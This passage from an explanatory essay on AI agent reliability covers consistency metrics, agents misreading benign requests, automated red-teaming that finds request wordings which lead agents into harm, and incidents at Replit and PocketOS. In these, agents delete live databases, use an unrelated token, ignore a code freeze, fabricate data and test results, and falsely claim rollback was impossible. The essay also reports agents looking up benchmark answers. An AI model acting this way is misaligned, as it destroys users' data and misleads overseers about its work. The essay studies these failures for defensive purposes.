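A weak agent can therefore look consistent because it keeps failing. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a results page that covers only GAIA, gives Claude 3 Haiku an outcome consistency of 0.84, although it got only 12.9 per cent of the questions right. GPT-5.5 got 62.8 per cent right but had a consistency of only 0.60. These figures imply that two runs of the same task would both succeed about 50 per cent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 8 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku. Pass^k, which counts only repeated success, would show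 GPT-5.5's large improvement over Claude 3 Haiku, which is not visible in the consistency score.

GPT-5.5's results varied with the kind of task. It was still far from dependable on GAIA. On the more structured τ-bench, it completed 79.5 per cent of tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.83, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

Rabanser and colleagues also had to correct their measure of outcome consistency. The formula in the February 2026 preprint mistakenly gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results, even one with four successes and one failure. Using that formula, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported outcome consistency of 30 to 75 per cent in *New Paper*. With the corrected formula and some newer models, the range is 55 to 87 per cent. The Princeton researchers also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers, for example on websites that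 hosted copies of the test, and they blocked the routes they had found. After these changes, they still found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so one objection is that reliability needs no separate attention. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds at perfect accuracy but argue that current agents are far from it. *Humanity's First Exam* tested newer models and found almost no variation between runs in the best of them, which supports the objection for short questions. Its results leave the question open for long tasks, where an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time can still vary a lot between runs.

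A straight line through the researchers' results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect going from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as going from 90 to 99. They think an agent that works alone where mistakes have serious consequences needs a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent before unpredictable failures stop mattering. At a billion requests a day, even a 99.999 per cent success rate would leave 10,000 failures daily.

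## Unusual but legitimate requests to agents

An agent can give the same result on every run and still be wrong every time about what the user wants. The archivist who asked an agent to keep the older copy of each duplicate file stated the unusual part of the request, but many users leave out the part that matters because they take it for granted.

### What a request leaves unsaid

Someone who asks an agent to help budget for a trip probably won't tell it to stay out of their bank account. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses an agent accessing the account as an example of overreach in a user study, along with an agent phoning the airport. Either step might help, but the user didn't authorize it. No request can rule out every such step, and people who hand over a task often don't know what steps it involves.

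*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as a risk of authorization rather than capability. An agent can complete the stated task and still do damage by taking steps that serve the goal but that the user never approved.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) lists three things an agent needs to know before it can act safely: which action the user intends, which object it applies to, and whether the effects will stay on a test system or reach one that other people depend on. "Delete the old backup" specifies the action, but not the object if the folder holds three old backups. A colleague could remember which one the user meant, or ask. An agent has only the request, whatever it can find on the computer, and tendencies from training that favour the most common meaning of the words.

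In a case from Jones, Zhang and colleagues, a user asked an agent to clean up a project's untracked files and build artifacts (files that software generates from the source code) and upload the changes. The project used Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. Untracked files are those that nobody has added to the stored versions. This project had no stored versions yet, so all its files were untracked, including the user's own work. The agent noticed this but still interpreted the request as covering every untracked file, so it ran Git's cleaning command. The command erased the whole project, and the agent then uploaded the empty project. Git had no earlier version to restore.

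The user presumably wanted to get rid of leftovers. The agent misread the request, and everything it did afterward was consistent with that misreading. Until it ran the command, it could easily have corrected the mistake by asking a single question.

### Misreadings and slips

An agent that plans to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save has interpreted the request correctly but made an error in carrying it out. Jones and colleagues call this a general mistake and expect it to become rarer as agents get more capable. In the Git case, the agent did exactly what it had planned, so more accurate clicking would not have helped.

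To tell misreadings from slips, researchers look at the reasoning that many agents write before each action. If the text shows the agent working towards the harmful step, the harm was part of the plan. This method can fail because the written reasoning may not reflect what led to the action, and some agents, such as OpenAI's Operator, don't show any.

The distinction is one of four characteristics they use to define an "unintended behaviour". First, the behaviour departs from what the user wanted, as far as a reasonable person could infer it from the request. Second, both the request and the computer's contents are benign. Third, the result is unsafe because it exposes private data, corrupts data or settings, or makes them unavailable. Fourth, the agent works towards that result deliberately, meaning that the action was part of its plan, whether or not it recognized the action as harmful.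 This excludes slips.

The main example concerns SSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network. A user asks an agent for a new account with restricted rights, which calls for a change to that account only. The agent misreads the request and turns on password logins for the whole machine. This opens every account to a weaker form of login, so a request meant to restrict access makes the machine easier to break into. The new account may still work as the user wanted, so a test of that account alone could miss the problem.

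### A search for harmful wordings

Harm of this kind is too rare to study by waiting for it to happen, so Jones and colleagues automated the search. They started with 66 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. For each task, a language model proposed plausible harms and slight rewordings of the task that would make those harms more likely. Three other models scored the proposals, and 361 passed. This stage cost about $225.

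An agent then carried out each reworded task on a virtual machine. One model summarised the agent's actions from its screenshots and written reasoning, and another judged whether the agent had done harm. If it hadn't, a further model analysed the failed attempts to elicit harm and suggested a new wording, for up to ten rounds. Before each new wording went to the agent, a panel of models checked that it sounded like a real user, allowed a safe interpretation and did not ask for the harm.

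The main agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. To make sure that any harm came from the rewording, Jones and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent had completed safely five times out of five in their original form. The search found rewordings that led the agent to cause harm for 72.5 per cent of the 109 remaining tasks that used basic system tools, and for 60.8 per cent of the 194 that involved several applications. In about a tenth of all searches, the judging model rated the harm high or critical.

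Three researchers reviewed a sample of the supposed successes and confirmed 77 per cent of those for Haiku by majority vote. Applying that rate to all the results would lower the two figures to about 56 and 47 per cent. The false alarms mostly concerned whether the action was harmful or whether the wording was innocent, and the researchers often disagreed about both.

Jones and colleagues also took 152 cases in which an agent had caused harm and reran each five times. Harm recurred in 57.6 per cent of the reruns, but in one case out of eight it never recurred. If every wording had caused harm 57.6 per cent of the time, only about one case in 70 would have had five harmless reruns. Some wordings therefore triggered harm reliably, while others had probably been followed by harm only by chance.

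Other agents were vulnerable to many of the same wordings. Jones and colleagues tried 117 human-verified wordings three times each on seven other agents. They had found 50 of the wordings with Haiku and 67 with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the agent, between 35.0 and 53.8 per cent of the wordings caused harm at least once. These figures are higher than the rate of harm per run, because a wording that causes harm in one run out of five has a 49 per cent chance of doing so at least once in three. The wordings found with Opus transferred better to all seven agents. Newer agents may be less vulnerable.

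A language model grouped the successful wordings by what they had in common. Of 87 verified cases with Opus, 31 involved a request to tidy up or leave only a finished product. In one, the user asked the agent to merge two spreadsheets and then clean up the desktop, and the agent deleted both originals. In 11 cases, the agent changed a system-wide setting when the task needed something narrower, as in the SSH example. In nine, a phrase about keeping something up to date led the agent to set up a process that never stopped, such as one that kept adding to a log file and risked filling the disk.

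Vague requests to share information also led agents to share too much. One user was writing to students who owed tuition and told the agent to include any supporting finance documents. The agent attached the full payment record, which showed every student's status to all the recipients. Jones and colleagues conclude that agents don't reliably preserve data, limit the scope of changes or grant only the necessary permissions unless told to.

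### What the percentages measure

The 72.5 and 60.8 per cent success rates come from a search that allowed up to ten attempts per starting point. On the first attempt, the agent did harm in 19 of the 109 system cases (17 per cent) and 26 of the 194 multi-application cases (13 per cent). Even these rates do not represent normal use, because a model had written each starting wording to make harm more likely.

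The original tasks come closer to normal use. Eight of the 66 were excluded from the Haiku results because, even without rewording, the agent did something the judging model considered unsafe in at least one of five runs. But OSWorld is not a sample of what people ask agents to do, and five runs are too few to estimate a precise rate. A task that went wrong one time in ten would still have a 59 per cent chance of five safe runs.

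A program wrote the reworded requests in order to cause harm, so they are not benign in origin, and Jones and colleagues refer in one passage to "adversarial instructions". The same words would be benign coming from someone who just wanted a tidy desktop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that innocent users could trigger these harms, provided they would plausibly write such sentences.

The models on the panel disagreed about whether the wordings were benign. In 1,271 assessments, OpenAI's o4-mini accepted 92 per cent of wordings as benign and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 33 per cent. The scoring scale also favoured ambiguity. A score of 100 meant that the safe interpretation was the most natural, and 80 meant an ideal balance between safe and unsafe interpretations. Successful wordings for the system tasks averaged 78. A careful human assistant might also have misunderstood some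 of them, but would ideally have asked before deleting anything.

Ji and colleagues studied vague requests without searching for the worst ones. They wrote a fully specified instruction for each of 69 software-maintenance tasks, then made 31 variants of each by replacing phrases according to fixed rules. The variants were less clear about the action or the object, or placed the work on a system where mistakes would spread. Five agents worked on isolated copies without having to ask for confirmation, and a program compared each copy before and after. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. (The paper's abstract gives the same range as a share of all runs.)

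This is not a rate for normal use either, because only one instruction in 32 was fully specified and all counted equally. But it shows that agents often overstep even when nobody has tuned the wording to make them do so. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the instructions left unclear which object they meant. Ji and colleagues connect this with the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent with a task on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live database.

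### A code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had also told the agent to always show him proposed changes before making them (SFist, 2025).

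The agent made the damage harder to deal with. It reportedly produced fake data and test results and wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, according to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. The Stack found that Replit's documentation said a rollback would also reverse database changes. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried a rollback against the agent's advice and got the data back.

Most of the details, including the wording of the instructions and the screenshots of the agent's replies, come from Lemkin alone. The deletion itself is better supported, since Replit's chief executive responded publicly and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company report that the company was able to recover the data.

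When Lemkin pressed the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates an account of its earlier behaviour in the same way as any other text. Another plausible explanation is that a request to change nothing is unusual for a coding agent, since nearly every other request calls for a change. Lemkin had stated the relevant constraint, so his request, unlike those in the experiments, was not underspecified.

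### A live database used as scratch space

On 28 July 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 5 had wiped a personal website's database within ten minutes. Antipov (2026) reconstructs the events from the post in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair problems with its structure and content.

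The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure. One Prisma command compares two versions of that structure. To do so, it can empty a disposable "shadow" database and replay the recorded changes there. The agent gave it the address of the live database as the shadow, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated record. Two tables disappeared entirely because that record did not include them. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

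The agent then stopped, checked the damage, told the developer that the database was gone, and admitted fault. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) calls the event "reported", and the developer is the only source for the account. The developer also said that older models had never wiped the database, but one person's experience is far too little evidence to compare failure rates.

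If the account is accurate, this looks more like a slip than a misreading. Comparing two structures was a reasonable step towards the repair the developer wanted, but the agent supplied the wrong address. Although the result for the developer was the same either way, Jones and colleagues would probably exclude the case unless the agent's reasoning showed that it had meant to empty the live database.

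### Asking first

Questions would have prevented many of the failures in the search experiment. A user who has to choose between deleting the original spreadsheets and keeping them will rarely choose wrongly. But questions also take time, and asking is worthwhile only when

p × H > c

where p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, H is the cost of a wrong guess and c is the cost of interrupting the user. This assumes that the answer settles the matter. Suppose an interruption costs $1. If the agent has a 30 per cent chance of choosing the wrong colour for a chart, and changing it later costs $2, the expected loss is 60 cents and the agent should go ahead. If it has a 1 per cent chance of deleting the wrong folder, at a cost of $5,000, the expected loss is $50 and it should ask. An agent that is 99 per cent sure should sometimes ask when one that is 70 per cent sure should not.

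The agents that Ji and colleagues tested showed little sign of making this trade-off. They acted almost as often when the system was described as shared or live.

Training can make agents better at recognizing vague requests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that an agent trained with its method responded to 85.6 per cent of vague instructions with a question. Across vague and clear instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95 per cent of the time. In practice, the share of its questions that are useful would depend on how common vague requests are. Suppose a user makes 100 requests a day, ten of them seriously ambiguous. An agent that questions 86 per cent of the ambiguous requests and 15 per cent of the others would ask about 22 questions a day, 13 or 14 of them unnecessary.

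People who get too many prompts may stop reading them. Ji and colleagues note that Anthropic found users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts, and that it cited approval fatigue as a reason to show fewer. Most of the approved actions may have been fine, so the figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless. The kind of question probably matters too. A permission prompt typically shows a command, which the user may not understand, whereas a question like "Do you still need the original spreadsheets?" is easy to answer.

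### Saying more

The alternative is to state the limits in the request. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that counted how often agents did things nobody had requested. In that test, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1 per cent of cases when the prompt didn't say what the agent was allowed to do, and in 0.0 per cent when it did.

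The survey suggests that the agent was checking its actions against the sentence instead of inferring the limits from the task. If so, the sentence would protect only what it mentions, and the user would have to foresee the danger. The Replit case also shows that an agent can break a limit the user has stated repeatedly.

General rules written once could reduce the effort. "Delete only files you created for this task" would cover the spreadsheets and the Git project, and "change settings only for the account I name" would cover the SSH case. Tidying, system-wide settings and endless background processes account for 51 of the 87 verified Opus cases, so a few rules might address more than half of them if the agent followed the rules. The rules would sometimes block something the user wanted, such as deleting old files, and the agent would then have to ask.

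Neither remedy seems likely to have prevented the loss in July 2026. Nothing in the account suggests that the agent was unsure which database it was using, so it had no reason to ask. A rule against touching the live database would have blocked the repairs that the developer had connected the agent to make. A narrower rule against using it as a shadow database would have worked, but only a developer who already knew how Prisma's command behaves would have thought to write one.

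## Why input boundaries and sandboxes help little

An instruction to leave the live database alone protects the database only if the agent follows it. Containment limits what reaches a system, or what the system can reach, without changing how the system behaves, so it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. Companies rely heavily on containment against attackers, but it helps less against a system's own mistakes.

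### Filters, operating limits and sandboxes

An *input boundary* is a rule or filter that decides which inputs a system accepts or trusts. Claude Code has one that scans the web pages, files and command results the agent reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that if a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the filter adds a warning to treat it with suspicion. This protects against people who plant instructions in documents, but the filter has nothing to detect in a user's vague request to tidy a folder.

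A driverless vehicle's *operational design domain* is the conditions in which its maker has approved it to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Outside those conditions, the operator keeps the vehicle parked or the vehicle stops somewhere safe. This is also a boundary on inputs, but it is meant to prevent accidents.

A *sandbox* is a computing environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can access. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can change files only in certain folders and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic presents these limits mainly as protection against a hijacked agent, which might otherwise alter system files or leak data. Account permissions can impose similar limits, such as letting an agent read database records but not change them.

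A sandbox designed to stop attackers may also prevent some honest mistakes, because it limits what an agent can reach whatever the reason for its action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a password that never enters the sandbox can't leak from there, whether through a careless user, an attacker or the agent's own inventiveness.

### The argument

The case against relying on containment for benign-input failures has five premises:

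1. An input boundary needs a rule that separates inputs that will cause harm from all the others.
2. A benign input comes from legitimate use, which the system exists to serve.
3. The boundary therefore either admits the input that causes the failure or turns away useful work along with it.
4. A sandbox limits what a system can reach, but the task itself requires some reach.
5. The harmful act is often one that the system had permission to perform.

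If all of these hold, containment will prevent few benign-input failures. They don't hold equally for every system.

### The price of a filter

Suppose a share p of inputs would cause a failure. A filter blocks a share t of those inputs and a share f of the harmless ones. Then

good requests refused per failure prevented = f(1 − p) / (tp)

Suppose a service receives a billion requests a day and would fail on 100 of them. Even a very accurate filter, one that blocked 90 per cent of the failing requests and only 0.1 per cent of the rest, would refuse about a million good requests a day to prevent 90 failures, or about 11,000 for each failure prevented. Refusing that many good requests would be justified only if the failures were very severe.

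An input filter works even less well when the system fails on the same input in some runs but not others. A rule that blocked the daily invoice would prevent the occasional swapped line, but it would also prevent every correct conversion.

Restricting inputs blocks far fewer successful uses for each failure prevented when failures concentrate in a condition that someone can name. If a car gets stuck on one flooded street in five, a rule against flooded streets gives up four successful crossings for each failure prevented, and most passengers would gladly take another route. A detector for unfamiliar inputs could replace the written rule, but it would involve the same trade-off between missed failures and refused requests.

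### Flooded streets

Waymo's response to flooding shows both the value and the weakness of an operating limit. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

That same day, Waymo tightened the weather and map limits for all 3,791 affected vehicles. When it filed its report more than two weeks later, it was still developing a permanent remedy. Engineers can impose an operating limit this quickly because they only have to know where the fault does damage before they work out its cause.

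On 20 May, a storm in Atlanta tested the limit. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's website reported that streets flooded before the National Weather Service had sent a flash-flood advisory (AJC, 2026). Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* adds that a driverless Waymo car got stuck before any of the company's own triggers had taken effect. Waymo said that one vehicle needed recovery and that the storm had briefly held up "a handful" of others.

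One passenger, an AJC videographer, spent two and a half hours on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. Her car got stuck three times, first when it pulled into a flooded church car park for safety. Later, under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although traffic was moving more easily in the other.

The limit excluded weather that tends to cause floods, as a proxy for water on the road, so it failed when the water arrived before the warning. It would presumably also fail if a water main burst on a sunny day. Waymo did not answer AJC's question about how its cars would respond to that.

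Pausing service earlier reduces this risk, but it also cancels every trip that would have stayed on passable streets. Waymo halted rides in five cities after the May storms (TTNews, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). On 18 November, several of its cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams before the company paused service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, Waymo paused rides across the Bay Area ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*).

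### Permission to do damage

An agent needs some access to do its task. Anthropic runs some of Claude's code in a container that has no access to the user's files and is discarded after each session. The company says that this keeps the possible damage very small but also limits what Claude can do. An agent repairing a program needs to change the program's files, and Anthropic warns users that an agent in a sandbox can still modify any project folder they let it write to.

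A harmful act often requires no more permissions than the task itself. In the SSH case that Jones and colleagues describe, the agent had to edit the machine's login settings to create the restricted account. The same permission allowed it to turn on password logins for everyone. Likewise, an agent must be able to delete files to clear away leftover ones, and the agent that erased a whole Git project needed only that permission.

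Anthropic lets users of one product give Claude access to a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deletion. This mode would have saved the two spreadsheets that an agent deleted after merging them. In the Git case, it would have blocked both the damage and the requested tidying.

"Permission" can mean what the computer allows or what the user has approved, and a sandbox enforces only the first. An agent often has more access than its task requires, because someone left a password in a file or, to save time, gave an account broad privileges. If the harmful act depends on that extra access, a tighter sandbox would stop it without blocking the task.

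In one case in Anthropic's internal incident log, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches, which are separate lines of work, from a shared code store. An agent that uploads code needs access to such a store, so a sandbox would have helped only if it allowed uploads and forbade deletions. In other cases, Claude copied an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database. The tasks probably required neither the token nor the live database, and if so, removing access to them would not have hindered the work.

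### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the events a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, before anyone had recovered the data. Mahmoud Abdelwahab then gave the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

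The agent, a coding tool called Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the storage that holds a database. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that programs use like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

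The same token could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers could not restrict them. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones for a single project or environment, but that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. Abdelwahab says project tokens limit where a program can act, whereas Crane also wanted limits on what it can do there. A token for managing the live project's domains might still have been able to delete that project's data, but a token for the staging environment alone should have failed.

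The deletion took a single command and, by Crane's account, nine seconds. Railway's system treated the command like any other request with a valid token. A volume deleted through Railway's website could be restored for 48 hours, but the agent's command deleted this one immediately.

The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the events but is weak evidence of the cause, as was the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

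Crane believed that the volume's backups had been deleted too, because Railway's documentation said that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

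According to Abdelwahab, the command had made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back and said Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of finding out. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes this and a statement from Cooper, who also described the token as having full permissions.

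The case supports the argument about inputs. The job was routine and a mismatched credential is an ordinary obstacle, so there was no reason for a filter to reject either. It does not support the argument about sandboxes, because a staging job required neither access to the live database nor a token for changing domains. A sandbox that hid the unrelated file would probably have prevented the deletion. A rule limiting which servers the agent could contact might not have, since Railway's system accepted commands for both staging and live volumes.

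But someone would have had to set up such a sandbox correctly, and Crane did not know that the token could delete anything. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the wider machine weakens the isolation. The live database that an agent wiped in July 2026 would have been harder to protect this way, because its owner had connected the agent to it for repairs, and the agent needed much of the access it misused.

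### Undoing the damage

PocketOS got its data back although nothing had prevented the failure. Reducing severity lowers the expected harm even if the system fails just as often. Suppose the hypothetical agent whose rare database wipes cost an average of $10 a task had a delay before permanent deletion, and this let people reverse 95 per cent of the wipes at a cost of $2,000 each. Average severity would fall from $1 million to $51,900 per wipe, and expected harm from $10 to 52 cents a task.

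**Delays.** Railway responded to the incident by extending its 48-hour delay to every deletion route and delaying the deletion of backups as well. Code excerpted in an earlier article by Abdelwahab shows the principle. When someone asks to delete a volume, the program marks it for deletion at a later time.

A delay works only if somebody notices in time. If the time until discovery follows an exponential distribution with mean m, people notice a share

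1 − e^(−w/m)

of deletions within a delay of length w. With a delay of two days, they would catch 98 per cent if discovery took half a day on average, but only 25 per cent if it took a week. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, because a whole business depended on the database. An archive that people open once a year would need a much longer delay.

**Backups** limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. With daily backups, a deletion at a random time loses 12 hours of work on average. Corruption that nobody notices is harder to repair. According to Railway's *Backups* page from before the incident, the company kept daily copies for six days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an agent had corrupted some records 40 days ago, every surviving daily and weekly copy would contain the error. A monthly copy from before the error would still exist, but restoring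 it would discard at least 40 days of work.

A safeguard against one accident may also fail to cover another that looks similar. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run a command inside a live database that deleted its contents asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that these were "two very different scenarios", because PocketOS had lost a whole volume. The command that emptied 22 tables in July also ran inside the database, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have helped.

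Crane called for destructive commands to require an approval that an agent can't give, such as a person typing the volume's name or answering a text message. This would very likely have saved the PocketOS database, since nobody there had asked for a deletion. But people are poor at spotting danger among routine prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in a session of ordinary ones. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it appeared early in the session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

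The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Crane. A confirmation that appears only before permanent deletion would also be rarer and more noticeable than the prompts in the experiment. This seems to matter, since in Anthropic's usage data users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them but only 3 per cent of requests to run a particular command.

Some harm can't be undone. When an agent attached every student's payment status to an email, a backup of the file would not have reversed the disclosure. Anthropic's scale for the severity of agents' actions reflects this. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 out of 10, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

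### Where the argument holds

Input boundaries and sandboxes help least with systems whose only output is an answer. Epic's sepsis model displays a score, and it needs no more access to display a wrong score than a right one. A sandbox would not have caught any of the cases the model missed in Michigan. The hospital did restrict the model's use by switching off its alerts early in the pandemic, but this stopped any useful warnings along with the false alarms. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that gives a wrong drug dose, although a filter for questions about doses might be worthwhile because the topic is easy to identify and the errors are serious.

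The premises about sandboxes hold almost completely for driverless cars, since a car that is allowed to steer can make a wrong turn. The claim that a boundary can't separate harmful inputs from others holds for a stopped school bus, which might be on any street, but much less for freeways or forecast storms. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. This boundary, based on time of day, would have avoided most of the violations, but it would also have kept the cars off the road during some of the busiest hours.

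The claim that input boundaries and sandboxes help little is too strong for agents. Filters do little about vague or unusual requests, but sandboxes and narrow permissions can stop any mistake that depends on access the task doesn't need. Where the task does need the access, as with repairs to a live database, backups and delays can still reduce a disaster to a short disruption, provided they cover the particular command and somebody notices the damage.

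As people give agents larger jobs, a smaller share of mistakes will probably depend on access the agent doesn't need. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, and that such access is now routine. An agent that maintains a service needs permission to restart and reconfigure it, so there is less unnecessary access to remove.

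## Estimating failures that no test has shown

A developer who can't block a failure can still try to estimate before release how often it will happen. But a system that is good enough to release may have passed every test, in which case dividing the number of failures by the number of tests gives an estimate of zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and a developer draws n test inputs independently from the same distribution as real use. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a clean test rules out any p that would have produced a clean test less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

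(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a million tests without a failure give an upper bound of three failures per million inputs, at 95 per cent confidence. A service with a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with that result. It might also fail far less often, because the rule gives only an upper bound. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of the service's traffic.

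The upper bound on the failure rate depends less on the confidence level than on the number of tests. After n tests with no failures, the bound is 4.6/n at 99 per cent confidence and 0.7/n at 50 per cent.

The bound covers only failures that the test recognizes. If the program that checks the answers notices half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Running the same prompts repeatedly also helps less than it seems to. A developer who runs 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each has a million results but only 1,000 independent prompts. The bound on the share of prompts that always fail is then three in 1,000. (As with pass^k, it matters whether failures come from inputs or from runs.)

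If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Repairing the fault changes the system, so the developer then has to, strictly speaking, restart the test count from zero.

### Road miles and flight hours

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same equation to driverless cars, with each mile as a test. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

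Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. To get within 20 per cent of the true rate, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96/0.2)²). If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars would have to drive even farther because deaths would be rarer.

Fleets have since grown. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). They now add about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take about 44 years.

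The 271 million miles are almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock asked for. They would support the claim only if nobody had died and the cars had stayed the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. A single release introduced the school-bus fault. If a release stays in service for two months, it covers about 33 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be nine per 100 million miles, about eight times the human rate.

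Common failures are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. Showing that a car crashes less often than human drivers therefore takes far fewer miles than showing that it kills people less often.

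Aviation engineers had already faced this problem with flight software. A common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 computers running in parallel. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish reliability at such levels.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an engineer starts out considering every failure rate equally plausible, then watches the software run for t₀ hours without failing. Averaging over the failure rates that still fit the record, the chance that it survives another t hours is

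t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one half, and the chance of a billion is one in a million. An engineer with good reasons to trust the design could start from a more favourable view, but most of the confidence in a very low failure rate would then come from those reasons rather than from the test.

### Forecasting from near misses

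A count of passes and failures doesn't show how close each test came to failing. Two models might both pass 1,000 tests even if one had a 5 per cent chance of failing on its worst prompt and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues, whose measure of worst-query risk appeared earlier, use these probabilities to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

The first step is to measure, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Running the prompt many times measures p directly, but 100 runs reveal little about probabilities below 1 per cent. If the behaviour is writing one particular sentence, the model's token probabilities give p in a single pass, however small it is.

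They then turn each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A higher p always gives a higher score, and the transform spreads out small probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero. It also makes it possible to use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict record floods. For many kinds of data, the share of cases above a high score shrinks by roughly the same factor with each further step up the scale. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

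log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

which is a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score stands for a rarity of about one in 1,000, the second highest for two in 1,000, and so on down to one in 100.

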